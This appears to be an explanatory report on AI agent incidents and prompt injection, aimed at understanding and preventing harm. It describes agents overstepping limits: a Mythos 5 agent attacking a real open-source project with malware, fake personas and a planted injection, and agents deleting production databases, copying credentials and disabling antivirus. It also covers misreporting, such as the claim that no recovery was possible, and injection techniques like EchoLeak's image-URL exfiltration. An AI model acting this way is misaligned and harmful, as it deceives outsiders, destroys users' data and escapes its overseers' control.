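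Irregular also played down the models' part, arguing that the incident revealed nothing notable about any model's capabilities or behaviour because the website lacked several common protections and most leading models could have broken into it. This is convincing about capabilities but much less so about behaviour, because Anthropic found large differences between models facing the same situation in its experiments, and the early Opus 4.6 at least tried to quit.

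Irregular has shut down the affected test and plans to check its fictional names before every run, since someone can register a matching domain at any time. It also intends to document each test's set-up with its customers, so that both sides know whether a connection should be open. Anthropic now requires outside testing firms to meet set conditions before they run its unreleased models without hacking safeguards. Its own pre-release checks now include an exercise with no permitted solution, to see whether a model will stop.

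## The UK AI Security Institute's agents act on the live internet

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, deliberately gave its agents internet access, whereas Anthropic's models had reached the internet by mistake. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, some of AISI's agents targeted real people and organisations online while trying to solve a hacking challenge. One agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented a second person to vouch for it.

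### A test with open internet access

AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for hacking exercises. It tested seven models in a total of 122 runs, and each agent had to retrieve a hidden flag. AISI's *Incident Report* says the agents had internet access because they needed to download tools and because a human attacker would have had it too. AISI had also switched off the developers' safety classifiers, as is common in such tests.

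Virtual machines separated the agents from the rest of AISI's systems, and no agent tried to break out. The virtual machines protected only AISI, however. Willison was most surprised that AISI had run the agents without any network sandboxing.

The agents' instructions set limits inside the simulation but not outside it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's later study of the incident, reports that in the most serious run the agent's own notes listed three connected networks as the target and a few internal systems as off limits. But the law firm Pinsent Masons, citing the technical report, noted that AISI had not "explicitly told" the agents what they could not do on the internet. AISI said it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

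AISI also gave some agents working on the harder range the wrong prompt, which was written for the easier one. This led them to believe they could not solve the challenge without going beyond its scope, and AISI thinks it pushed them towards more extreme methods. The wrong prompt can't be the whole explanation, because in some runs an agent with the correct prompt behaved the same way.

### Nineteen actions in ten runs

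AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions, nearly all of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Agents used fake identities to deceive people, and sent them messages and files meant to get malicious code onto their machines. They planted prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material for another AI agent to read and follow. Agents also cooperated with each other. One left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found these messages and used the accounts.

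SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* lists some less severe actions. For example, when GitHub suspended an agent's account for hosting malicious code, the agent appealed.

These counts are a poor guide to how often agents would behave this way elsewhere. Most of the 19 actions came from one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, and the runs were not independent, since some agents built on what earlier ones had left behind.

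Willison thought the outcome "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and the missing classifiers. That set-up made the attacks possible, but it doesn't explain why Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs in which AISI found unsanctioned action. AISI used the same set-up throughout the exercise and found no such action in the other 112 runs.

### The attack on an open-source project

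On GitHub, anyone can propose a change to a public project's code by opening a pull request. The project's maintainer decides whether to merge it. An attacker who gets malicious code merged can reach everyone who installs the software, which is why this is called a supply-chain attack.

The agent searched GitHub for words related to the theme of its challenge and found myNetwork, a real project unrelated to the test. It decided taking over this project would get it into the simulated network. Part of its evidence was that the developer's email address used a domain that also appeared in the test network's records. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that those records showed only visits to common outside services, which implied no connection to this developer.

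The agent submitted a pull request containing hidden malware. It also emailed the maintainer and another developer under invented names. Some of the emails carried malicious downloads intended to steal the credentials the agent needed to merge the change itself. On another project by the same developer, it hid a prompt injection aimed at the developer's AI coding assistant.

Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, noticed the malware and posted a public warning. The agent denied the accusation, changed the code to look harmless and kept urging the maintainer to merge it. It then used a second account to pose as a satisfied user who had checked the code independently. In its reasoning, the agent planned to delay this comment "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated".

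Demir did not know he was arguing with an AI agent, and the two accounts made him doubt his own conclusion. He ran the code in his own sandbox and used Claude to help evaluate it, which confirmed that the code was malicious. The maintainer also confirmed this and closed the pull request for security reasons.

### Human review as the control that held

In its summary, AISI credits a human maintainer with catching the code. SC Media's fuller account, based on Reuters reporting, shows that the first warning came from an outsider, Demir. The maintainer still made the key decision, but it is unclear whether the maintainer would have spotted the malware without Demir's warning.

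Review worked here because the project's rules required a person to approve changes to the code, and the agent controlled neither reviewer. Demir also tested what the code did, which was better evidence than anything posted from the two accounts. A reviewer who had relied on the discussion would have seen two apparent users in favour of the change and one against.

Checking the code was risky. Willison describes a diagram in AISI's technical report that shows the agent briefly gaining access to the sandbox of an outsider, apparently Demir, who had become suspicious and tested the code. If he had run it on his everyday computer, the agent would have gained access to that computer instead.

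The agent also tried to bypass the review. If its emails had captured the maintainer's credentials, it could have approved its own change. It also left a fake automated message for other AI agents, claiming that the change had been approved and was ready to merge. On a project that lets AI agents merge code, one of them might have merged the change because of that message.

One catch is weak evidence of how often reviewers succeed, because a reviewer who misses half of all malicious changes would still catch a single one half the time. Agents can also try again with little effort. If reviewers caught 90 percent of malicious changes and each attempt were independent, an agent making ten attempts would have about a 65 percent chance of getting at least one through. The true figure could be lower if reviewers become suspicious after the first attempt, or higher if they tire after several.

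AISI reached a similar judgement. It found no resulting real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on human vigilance. It said no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent. Demir and the maintainer were also outsiders who had never agreed to serve as safety controls for a British government test.

### AISI's response

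On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring, which had not been designed to watch the test, flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The agent had been using Tor to get past some of GitHub's restrictions. Staff began reading the agent's records within minutes and soon found the malicious pull request.

The unsanctioned activity had been going on since 25 July when the alert came. Within an hour, AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines. It suspended access across the organisation to four models, including Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It also worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. AISI published its report a week later.

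AISI admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and had not reconsidered soon enough as models improved. It paused its riskiest hacking tests and promised three changes:

- Staff must justify internet access for each test, where it used to be the default, and finer network controls limit what agents can reach.
- Monitors watch each test as it runs and can flag or block actions outside its scope.
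- Test designers assume that a capable model may exceed its task, limit in advance what it could do, and check that the intended solution works.

By 1 October, AISI had made these changes with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber security authority, and could resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI is still working on the remaining security improvements and has been auditing its past tests for similar behaviour it may have missed.

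The first change matters most for people outside AISI, because it stops agents from reaching GitHub and deceiving people there. The July set-up had relied on the models behaving well, but AISI (2026) later wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

### Whether the agent knew its targets were real

AISI said in August that it could not tell when the agent understood it was acting in the real world. At one point the agent concluded that "GitHub is genuinely real", according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Even so, it seems to have kept treating the developers as part of the exercise.

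Järviniemi and colleagues reran the attack in a simulation to find out how much the evidence mattered. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary because it can only process a limited amount of text at once. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious pull request, inserted up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no link to the test, and let Mythos 5 continue from there.

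When asked directly, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was harmful and out of scope only after about four of these edits. But even with all 16 edits, it continued the attack, or at least prepared to, in all 25 runs. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25. An explicit prohibition in the agent's notes therefore helped a great deal but did not reliably stop the attack. The researchers did not test a prohibition in the original instructions, where operators would normally put it.

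They call this "motivated reasoning", because the bad arguments all favoured carrying on. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 cited the project's file of instructions for Claude in 90 percent of its answers, taking it as a sign that the target was planted. But many human programmers keep such a file because they use Claude to write code. In 17 percent of answers, it reasoned that responsible test designers would never have it attack a stranger, so the maintainer could not be one. This assumes that the designers had intended the attack.

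Opus 5.5 was the only one of the seven models compared that never continued the attack. The other six often continued it in situations where, if asked, they said it would harm real people. This gap between what the models said and what they did depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of the gap in three models.

The researchers then built 100 simulated scenarios, each starting with a summary of failed attempts at a hacking challenge, and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

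| Model | Runs with attempted delivery | Main reason given when it did not attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
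| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, mostly because something blocked it, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might have gone further. Opus 4.8's rate may be too low because it ran out of room for text in about three-quarters of its runs. GPT-6 Astra's rate is hard to interpret because in 89 percent of runs the model correctly stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

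The low rates for Anthropic's newer models may be misleading for a different reason. These models suspected far more often than Mythos 5 did that they were in an alignment test, and a model that suspects this may behave well only for the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say their data can't separate the two explanations.

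These findings also raise a problem for one of AISI's planned fixes, which is to use language models as monitors. The monitors could accept an agent's bad arguments, as Anthropic's offline monitor did with Mythos 5.

Anthropic built the model and AISI designed the test, so each has an interest in how much blame falls on the other. They shared findings as they worked and published separate analyses on 23 October, including Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI is giving METR the transcripts for an independent review.

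## Agents on ordinary tasks destroy data or exceed their permissions

Agents also do damage during ordinary work, when nobody has asked for an attack and no outsider has interfered. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists 92 such failures among 487 public records, though public reports can't show how often agents fail. In two well-known cases, a coding agent deleted a company's live data, first on the programming service Replit in July 2025 and then at the software company PocketOS in April 2026.

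### Replit's agent deletes a database during a code freeze

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for people who build software businesses. In July 2025 he spent nine days "vibe coding" an app on Replit, describing what he wanted in plain language and leaving the agent to write the software. On 18 July he found that the agent had deleted his production database, which held live data, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). The database had contained records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

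Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the live system. When he questioned the agent, it replied that it had broken an explicit instruction not to proceed without human approval, according to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025). Lemkin also said he had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. Those warnings may not all have concerned the deletion, because SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* links them to unauthorised code changes. When he tried to impose another freeze on 20 July, the agent broke it within seconds.

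Replit gave the agent direct access to the development database, so it did not have to look for or steal a credential. The live app used that same database, though Lemkin's team had assumed it had a separate one. When some of the agent's queries came back empty, it ran destructive commands. It later said it had "panicked", but that is weak evidence of the cause, since a model will produce a plausible explanation whenever someone asks for one.

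The agent then told Lemkin that he could not get the data back because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried Replit's rollback function anyway, and it worked. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covered database changes. SaaStr called the agent's answer a deception but also noted that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation, so the agent may simply have been mistaken. Either way, Lemkin nearly lost the data by trusting the agent's advice about recovery.

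Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible". Within days the company announced automatic separation of development and production databases, with the agent restricted to the development database by default. According to *Development and production*, in Replit's current documentation, a published app gets its own production database. Replit also promised a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss changes without the agent making any. SaaStr doubted that this mode would enforce a freeze.

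### PocketOS loses its database in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The founder, Crane, recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent ran into a credential mismatch and, although nobody had asked it to delete anything, decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems.

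The agent needed a token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token for adding and removing web domains, without realising that it also allowed the holder to delete volumes. The agent sent Railway a single command to delete the volume that held the production data, and Railway carried it out in nine seconds without asking for confirmation.

One of the agent's safety rules prohibited "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly asked for them. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, so the rule, read literally, did not cover deleting a storage volume. The agent still listed this rule among those it had broken when Crane asked for an explanation. It also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, despite a rule against guessing.

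Crane and Railway disagree about whether customers could restrict a token's access. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full permissions and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. Railway's Abdelwahab replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project. He conceded that the process for creating tokens didn't make these options obvious and that the easiest way to create one gave it too much access.

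Both may be partly right. The tokens Abdelwahab describes limit where their holder can act, but apparently not what it can do there. A token for the whole PocketOS project might therefore still have allowed the deletion, while one limited to staging would probably have prevented it. Crane wanted a token that could only edit domains.

The deletion mostly harmed PocketOS's customers. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping customers reconstruct later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. He wrote his account while he still believed the rest of the data might be gone. Railway later recovered it, and both Railway and PocketOS had confirmed this by 30 April, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from SF-based Cursor goes haywire, deletes database* (Leib,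 2026).

### Why an instruction is not a permission limit

A model receives an instruction such as "do not change anything" as text, along with the task, the files the agent opens and the error messages it gets back. All of this text influences what the agent does next. Training makes a model likely to follow the instruction, but nothing outside the model checks whether it has.

A permission differs from an instruction because other software enforces it. If an agent's account can only read a database, the database rejects any delete command from that account, however the agent interprets its instructions. Lemkin could have enforced his code freeze if Replit had let him suspend the agent's permission to change the production system. Instead, he could only ask the agent not to make changes.

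Crane also concluded that "system prompts are advisory, not enforcing." He cited an earlier case in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction and immediately ran more commands. A Cursor employee blamed a critical bug in the feature that was supposed to restrict the agent. Software limits can fail too, but their maker can find and fix the bug, while there may be no faulty code to fix when a model disregards an instruction.

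Instructions are still useful because they make harmful attempts less frequent and cover decisions that permissions can't. An agent that corrects customers' addresses needs permission to change them, and permissions can't distinguish a good correction from a bad one. But instructions can't replace a limit on actions the task never requires, such as deleting the whole database.

An enforced limit also has to cover every route to the action. Railway's dashboard delayed the deletion of a volume by 48 hours so that customers could change their minds, but the agent at PocketOS used an older programming interface that deleted volumes immediately. Abdelwahab recommends Railway's newer connection for agents, which keeps no tokens on the user's disk and offers a fixed set of tools, "so it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". That claim is too strong, because an agent with the newer connection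 could still find an old token in a file and use it to bypass the connection.

Confirmation steps have the same weakness if the agent can complete them. Crane wants services to require approval that an agent can't give itself. One of his suggestions is typing the name of the volume, but an agent can do that as easily as a person. He also suggests approval by text message, which is stronger as long as the agent can't read the messages.

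### Backups that the same credential can delete

Railway kept customers' ordinary volume backups inside the volume itself, and warned in its documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Such a backup can help someone undo a bad edit, but it gives no protection against a credential that can delete the volume, because the same command deletes both the data and the backup.

PocketOS was lucky that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, in case of hardware failure or natural disaster. Abdelwahab does not say which copy Railway used for the recovery. He says the agent's command had also made the backups look unavailable, which helps explain why Crane did not know for more than 30 hours whether anything had survived.

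Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to backups and to deletions through the programming interface. An agent with a token can still request a deletion, but people now have two days to notice the mistake and recover the data, provided that somebody is looking and the same token can't be used to skip the wait. Similarly, Replit's rollback saved Lemkin's data because the agent's access didn't extend to the saved versions. If it had, the agent's claim that it had destroyed every version of the database might have been true.

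### GPT-5.6 Sol goes beyond what users asked for

The Replit and PocketOS incidents became public because the users complained. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed similar behaviour by GPT-5.6 Sol before any customer had reported it. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes an internal incident in which a user authorised the model to delete virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. The model couldn't find them where it looked, so it deleted work on machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking. It shut down running processes and forcibly removed working copies of code. When the user objected, it stopped and acknowledged that unsaved work on one of the machines might be lost.

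In another case, a user asked the model to keep a data-processing job running, but the job failed because it couldn't read its files in cloud storage. The model searched hidden folders for stored credentials, copied them to another machine and restarted the job. The user had not authorised any of this. As at PocketOS, the agent found credentials and used them as if it had permission.

OpenAI attributes such behaviour to the model's eagerness to finish the task and its tendency to read instructions as permitting anything not clearly prohibited. OpenAI suspects that greater persistence is part of the reason, and found that instructions emphasising persistence can make the problem worse.

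In OpenAI's simulated tests, GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, to take actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling a monitoring system. OpenAI took records of its staff's coding sessions, stopped them partway through and let each model continue with simulated tools. A monitor then rated the results from 0 to 4, with these actions at level 3. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size in its staff's real use of the model. It describes the absolute rates as low but gives no figure in its discussion. It had seen no level 4 cases, in which the action is part of a broader misaligned plan.

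A separate test with published scores measures whether a model can work on a task without overwriting a user's changes. The testers deliberately place these changes in the model's way.

| Model | Avoided overwriting | Avoided overwriting and completed the task correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (cheaper) | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (cheapest) | 0.73 | 0.32 |

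The test is deliberately difficult, so these scores don't mean that GPT-5.6 Sol destroys data in 17 percent of ordinary tasks. The decline may be partly because OpenAI stopped relying on extra cautious instructions to prevent overwriting and instead trained GPT-5.6 to avoid it without them. A commentary, *GPT-5.6 The System Card*, welcomed that change but described the decline as "a scary place to see performance going backwards".

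Users soon reported losses of their own. According to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, one published a screenshot in which the agent wrote that it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests" that cleared a production database. The investor Matt Shumer lost almost all the files on his Mac.

OpenAI investigated a handful of reports and found a common pattern, according to a statement by its employee Thibault Sottiaux quoted in Willison (2026). The model tried to set up a temporary folder by changing HOME, the setting that tells programs where a user's personal files are, and then deleted the real home folder by mistake. This mostly happened when users had given the agent full access to their computer, with no sandbox or auto-review.

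OpenAI called the deletions extremely rare, promised extra safeguards and is steering users towards safer permission settings, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. Those settings should help more than the system card's advice to supervise the agent's work, particularly on long tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* objected that inexperienced users probably won't notice that an agent has overstepped until the damage is done, and that people want capable agents so that they don't have to supervise them. Even someone watching closely would have had very little time to stop the deletion at PocketOS.

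### Irregular's experiments in a simulated company

Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, published in March 2026, describes agents that, unlike those in the cases above, tried to break through security barriers. Irregular also runs hacking tests, but it gave these agents ordinary office work at a fictional company, MegaCorp. The agents ran on publicly available models from leading AI developers, which Irregular does not name.

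| The agents' job | The request | The obstacle | What they did in some runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on the company's internal wiki | A user wants to know when the chief executive will step down, which is in a restricted report | The wiki denies access | Found a secret key in the wiki's source code, forged an administrator's login and read the report |
| Saving files to a backup server | An attacker posing as staff asks for a download that contains malware | Antivirus software blocks it | Found an administrator's password in a script, switched off the antivirus protection and saved the file |
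| Writing posts for social media | A malicious user wants a post that includes login details, and claims that management approved it | A filter blocks posts that contain passwords | Disguised the password, and in rare cases hid it in invisible characters |

The agents refused in most runs of the social media scenario, and they were also likely to refuse in the backup scenario once the antivirus software had blocked the download. Irregular gives no exact rates. Its aim was to show that such harmful behaviour can happen. A few detailed examples are enough for that, but they are little help in estimating how often a company should expect it.

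The second and third scenarios involved someone with bad intentions, but that person never told the agents to get around the antivirus software or the filter. In the first, the user only asked a research system for information. A lead agent in that system assigned work to an analyst agent. When the analyst reported that it could not open the document, the lead agent, without being told to, claimed that the board was "FURIOUS" and ordered the analyst to use every exploit it could.

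### How far the prompts pushed the agents

None of the prompts mentioned security. Irregular considers their wording normal for commercial agents, but it was forceful. The lead agent's instructions told it "Do not take no for an answer!" and to have its analysts "creatively work around any obstacles". The backup agent's instructions told it not to accept errors for any reason. Agents that took these instructions literally had some reason to treat a page that denied access as an obstacle to work around, and a blocked download as an error they shouldn't accept.

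Irregular also made the attacks easier. It left a working administrator's password in a script that the backup agent could read. The wiki's access-denied page invited visitors to report vulnerabilities and pointed them to a list of earlier ones. Irregular thinks this encouraged the analyst to look for more.

Irregular's description of MegaCorp contradicts its claims that the company "did everything right" by conventional standards and that poor implementation did not cause the controls to fail. Irregular calls leaving passwords in files a common bad practice, and an agent that can read an administrator's password does not really operate under least privilege.

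Irregular reports no comparison runs with calmer prompts, so its experiments don't establish how much of the behaviour came from the wording. Other evidence suggests that forceful wording contributes to such behaviour but isn't required for it. OpenAI found that emphasising persistence can make GPT-5.6 Sol overstep more, yet PocketOS's agent had rules urging caution and still searched for a token. Irregular also cites a real case from February 2026 in which a login check prevented a coding agent from stopping a web server. Without any instruction to attack, the agent found another way to get full administrator rights and used it. Irregular therefore doubts that changing "be creative" to "be creative but not malicious" would reliably fix the problem.

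### Damage that needs hacking skill and damage that does not

The agents needed no cyber capability to delete Lemkin's database, wipe home folders or clear the wrong virtual machines, because they already had the access to do so. A faulty script with the same access could have done as much harm. Narrower permissions would have prevented the damage however badly the agents behaved.

Three agents needed slightly more skill: PocketOS's agent, GPT-5.6 Sol when it copied stored credentials, and MegaCorp's backup agent when it used the password. Each had to search for a credential and work out how to use it, but none had to find a software flaw. To prevent such incidents, an organisation has to restrict what each credential can do and keep powerful ones out of files that an agent can read, as well as restricting the agent's own account.

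Forging the wiki login took hacking skill. The analyst had to read the program's source code, recognise that the key in it could sign a false login, and then create one the wiki would accept. The wiki had correctly refused the analyst's first request for the report, and a less skilled agent would have had to stop there. The more capable the model, the more a company depends on its permission checks having no flaws.

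## Outsiders take control of agents that companies have deployed

An outsider can sometimes misuse a company's agent without breaking into anything, by putting instructions in the emails, web pages or documents the agent reads. This is called prompt injection. In AISI's test, the Mythos 5 agent tried it on a developer's coding assistant.

### How prompt injection works

Suppose an employee gives an agent access to a mailbox and asks for a summary of the new messages each morning.

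1. An outsider sends an email containing an instruction to forward recent invoices to an outside address. The instruction may be in white text on a white background, so that a person would not see it.
2. The agent opens the email to summarise it. The model now has the employee's request and the outsider's instruction in front of it, both as text.
3. The model takes the instruction as part of its job.
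4. The agent forwards the invoices. The mail server allows this because the employee's account has permission to send email.

The third step often fails because developers train models to ignore instructions that arrive this way, but training only makes models less likely to obey them. Websites once had a similar problem with SQL injection, and programmers largely solved it by sending commands and data to the database separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. Language models have no such separation. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre made this comparison in December 2025 and warned that prompt injection may never be fixed as completely.

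Security specialists have long called a program in this position a "confused deputy". An attacker who lacks the program's authority tricks the program into using it. The attack requires neither hacking skill from the agent nor a password from the outsider. Prompt injection therefore depends mostly on autonomy, access and weak controls, three of the four conditions for an incident.

### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

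In June 2025, Willison described a "lethal trifecta" of abilities: reading private data, taking in text from untrusted sources, and sending information out. An agent with all three can steal data for whoever wrote the text. The theft requires all three because the agent needs access to data worth stealing, a way to receive the outsider's instructions, and a way to send the data out.

An agent that can't send email may still be able to leak data by loading a web page, a route that is easy to miss. The web address itself can carry the data. If the agent requests a page whose address ends in a customer's account number, the website's owner can read the number in the site's logs.

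Willison's rule is about theft, but an agent can also do damage without sending anything out, for example by deleting a database. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", published in October 2025, covers such damage by widening the third ability from communicating to either communicating or changing things. Meta recommends that an agent have no more than two of the three abilities unless a person supervises it. Many useful agents break this rule. For example, an assistant needs all three abilities to read incoming email, look up the customer's records and send a reply.

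### The Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a way to steal data from Copilot with a single email.

The attacker's email looked like ordinary business correspondence. The attacker addressed the instructions to the employee and never mentioned AI, which got the email past the classifier Microsoft used to catch prompt injections. The email stayed in the inbox until the employee asked Copilot about a related subject. Copilot then searched for relevant material and retrieved the email along with the company's own documents.

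The instructions told Copilot to put the most sensitive information it had retrieved into the web address of an image. When Copilot displayed its answer, the employee's browser tried to load the image, which sent the address and the data in it over the internet. Microsoft allowed images only from approved sites, but Aim found Microsoft services on the approved list that would forward the request to an outside server.

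The employee didn't have to click a link or even open the email. Copilot did nothing obviously dangerous. It only searched and wrote an answer, and the data left through the browser.

Aim had reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers before the disclosure. Microsoft said no customers had been affected. EchoLeak shows that the attack was possible in a widely used product, but no harm from it has been documented.

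### Malicious add-ons for OpenClaw

Attackers were less restrained with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became very popular in January 2026. It runs on the user's computer and can read files, run commands and use their email and messaging accounts. Users extend it with "skills", add-ons that consist mostly of written instructions for the agent, sometimes with programs attached. Users can download skills from ClawHub, a public marketplace where almost anyone could publish one.

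On 1 February 2026, the security company Koi Security reported that 341 of the 2,857 skills it had checked on ClawHub, about 12 percent, were malicious. It linked 335 of them to a single campaign. These skills posed as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency wallet trackers, and their instructions required the user to install other software first. On a Mac, this was a program that steals passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency.

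A skill is a more direct way in than an email because the agent is supposed to follow a skill's instructions. A model trained not to follow commands in emails could still follow a malicious skill. Koi's 12 percent figure measures how contaminated the marketplace was, but Koi did not count the victims. OpenClaw soon began scanning new skills for malware, though such scans can miss harmful instructions written in plain English.

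Another attack that month installed OpenClaw on people's computers without their permission. Cline, which makes a coding agent, used an AI agent to sort public bug reports on GitHub. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that an outsider could put instructions in a report's title to make the sorting agent run the outsider's code, and could then reach the credentials Cline used to publish its software. Khan made this public on 9 February. On 17 February, somebody used a stolen credential to publish an altered version of Cline's program that also installed OpenClaw. People downloaded it about 4,000 times in the eight hours before Cline replaced it.

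Khan believes the attacker had found and copied his test of the flaw. If so, a prompt injection reached thousands of computers. The attack did little damage only because the software it installed, OpenClaw, is legitimate. The attacker could as easily have installed software that steals passwords.

### Five months of preparation at Binance

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. American law enforcement agencies blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). North Korea denies it.

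Binance published its findings on 3 November. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) gives the fullest account of them. The hackers used the computers of three employees, whom Muncaster calls Engineers A, B and C.

| Date | What the hackers did | How |
|---|---|---|
| June | Infected the computer of Engineer A, who worked on the wallet systems | A search advert led to a malicious copy of Homebrew, a tool for installing software on Macs |
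| September | Infected Engineer B's work computer | A fake job interview included a malicious coding assignment |
| 20 October | Took over the computers of Engineers A and C | They used an internal AI tool through Engineer B's computer |
| 29 October | Attacked the service that signs transfers from Binance's wallets | They logged on to Engineer C's computer and used credentials stolen from Engineer A |

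Binance noticed the June infection, replaced the computer and changed the credentials. By then the hackers had learned what Engineer A did and who A's colleagues were.

The fake job interview took the most human effort. Engineer B was looking for a new job, and someone posing as a project director made contact through a genuine recruitment site. A supposed HR representative shared a social media account full of personal photos and videos to build trust. According to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026), Engineer B also had a video call with the invented company's supposed chief executive. The interview assignment ran malicious code as soon as Engineer B set it up, and the computer's security software did not detect it.

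On Engineer A's computer, the hackers found a token that let them deploy containers (packaged programs) on Binance's systems. Nine days later, they used it to run a script against the signing service. Within four minutes, they had taken 233 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, from five of Binance's wallets, and they then took other cryptocurrencies. They were still taking money nearly four hours after the first transfer, while Binance tried to lock down its systems, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026).

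A cryptocurrency wallet has a private key, a secret number that authorises payments from it. Binance said in its first statement, *Security Incident Update*, that it had found no evidence that any of these keys had leaked. The hackers apparently didn't need them, because they could get the service that held the keys to approve the transfers. This signing service was a confused deputy too, though as far as anyone has reported, it involved no AI.

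By 3 November, around $2.85 billion of the money had been frozen or intercepted. Binance promised to cover its customers' losses.

### What the hijacked AI tool contributed

In the more detailed account, the hackers used the AI tool to reach two employees' computers, then used the stolen token to reach the wallets. Some coverage overstates the tool's role. Constantin, for example, writes that the hackers used it "to take control of the exchange's wallets".

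The AI tool was still important to the attack. Binance had shut the hackers out of Engineer A's computer in June, and the tool got them into the replacement, which held the token they needed. They had already fooled two engineers and spent months on the attack, so they might have found another way in, but a third deception would have taken time and given Binance another chance to notice.

Binance has not explained what the tool was for or how the hackers misused it. They may have used prompt injection, or they may have typed requests into it as Engineer B, whose computer they controlled. In the second case, even perfect resistance to prompt injection would not have helped. Binance's chief executive, Richard Teng, said publicly that the hackers' software destroyed its own traces as it ran, so Binance may not know all the details. The company has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls.

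In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argued that the only new thing about the theft was the victim's AI tool. Segal said no model was needed for the other steps, which were a poisoned software tool, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and a deployment permission that was too broad.

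That seems right about what the theft required, but it doesn't show that the hackers worked without AI, which could have helped them write the malware or invent the recruiter's company. Segal doesn't claim to have inside knowledge. The hackers then laundered the money through about 12,000 wallets in some 40,000 transactions. This looked like the work of an agent, but Tom Robinson of Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency, said publicly that it was probably ordinary automation overseen by people, Greig reports.

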